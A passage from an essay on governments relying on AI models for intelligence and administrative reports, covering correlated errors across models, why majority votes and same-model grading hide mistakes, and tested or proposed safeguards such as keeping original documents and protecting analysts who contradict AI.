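AI also makes it easier to catch a lie if it can compare records that the liar doesn't control. Software that matched meat sales in Moscow and the regions around Ryazan with Ryazan's own deliveries could have revealed within weeks that much of the new meat came from elsewhere. Officials in Ryazan could have invented any number of consistent receipts, but those would all have come from a single source and would not have changed the sales records in Moscow.

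### Three offices with one model

If three independent channels each miss a danger 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If three offices rely on one model that misses it 20% of the time, all three could miss it up to 20% of the time, though the figure could be lower because the offices may give the model different documents.

Partial independence helps less than expected. If half of each office's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, and the other half are independent, all three will still miss the danger about 10% of the time. The Qing emperors got more independent reports through overlapping secret memorials, whose writers didn't know who else was reporting.

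Different AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of buying from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

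These percentages measure how often two models agree when both fail, not how often both fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often models fail together. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

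At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include a correct answer about as often. Someone using the models would still have to decide which one to believe. Disagreement between the models is a useful reason to go back to the documents, but a system that passes on only the majority's answer hides that disagreement, much as the computer in Saigon hid the unrounded hamlet scores.

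Shared errors also weaken automatic checking. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overrating was often greater for models from the same company. A ministry that checks district reports with the same model the districts used to write them could easily approve the model's mistakes. Sensors and satellites are more useful checks because their data doesn't come from the text the models were trained on.

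### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Parikh's experiment supports hiding the leader's preference from the model, but it covered only everyday choices. The documents may also reveal the leader's opinion anyway.

Using models from several makers has also been tested, with the discouraging results described above. The Pentagon's platform offers models from three companies, but this does little to catch errors if each official consults only one. Ellis wants the CIA to have several suppliers for a different reason, so that no single company can restrict what the agency does. Politics can also limit which models agencies use. Earlier in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic brought a legal challenge against the order.

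The Scottish consultation partly tested the value of keeping the original documents, because officials could measure the tool's errors only by reading the responses. Checking the tool's themes took a median of 23 seconds per response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). At that pace, one person could check 2,000 responses in about 13 hours. The consultation did not test whether ministers make better decisions when they can see the originals.

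Forecasting contests already score AI predictions against what happens. A government could score the advice it receives in the same way if it recorded the question and the advice before the outcome was known. Judging old reports by standards other than the outcome is riskier. In a February 2026 press release, the CIA announced that it would retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the past decade, which a board that advises the president had identified after reviewing hundreds. The stated grounds were poor professional standards and a lack of political independence. Both are matters of judgment, and a board with ties to the president may not judge them impartially. If the agency's AI tools learn its standards from such decisions, they could apply the same judgment to every new draft.

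Measures to protect staff who contradict AI are still mostly proposals. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, worries that analysts will give AI assessments too much weight because of their authoritative tone. Pfaff recommends marking which parts of a report came from AI, requiring analysts to argue the other side, and keeping logs so that investigators can trace mistakes. These ideas are sensible, but Pfaff doesn't report testing them.

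Dissenters need protection because they will usually be wrong when they disagree with a good model. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, an analyst is right on 80, and their errors are independent. The analyst will disagree with the model 26 times and be right only eight times. A manager who looks only at that record might tell the analyst to stop objecting, even though the objections would have caught eight of the model's ten mistakes.

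Someone also needs time to investigate such objections. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).
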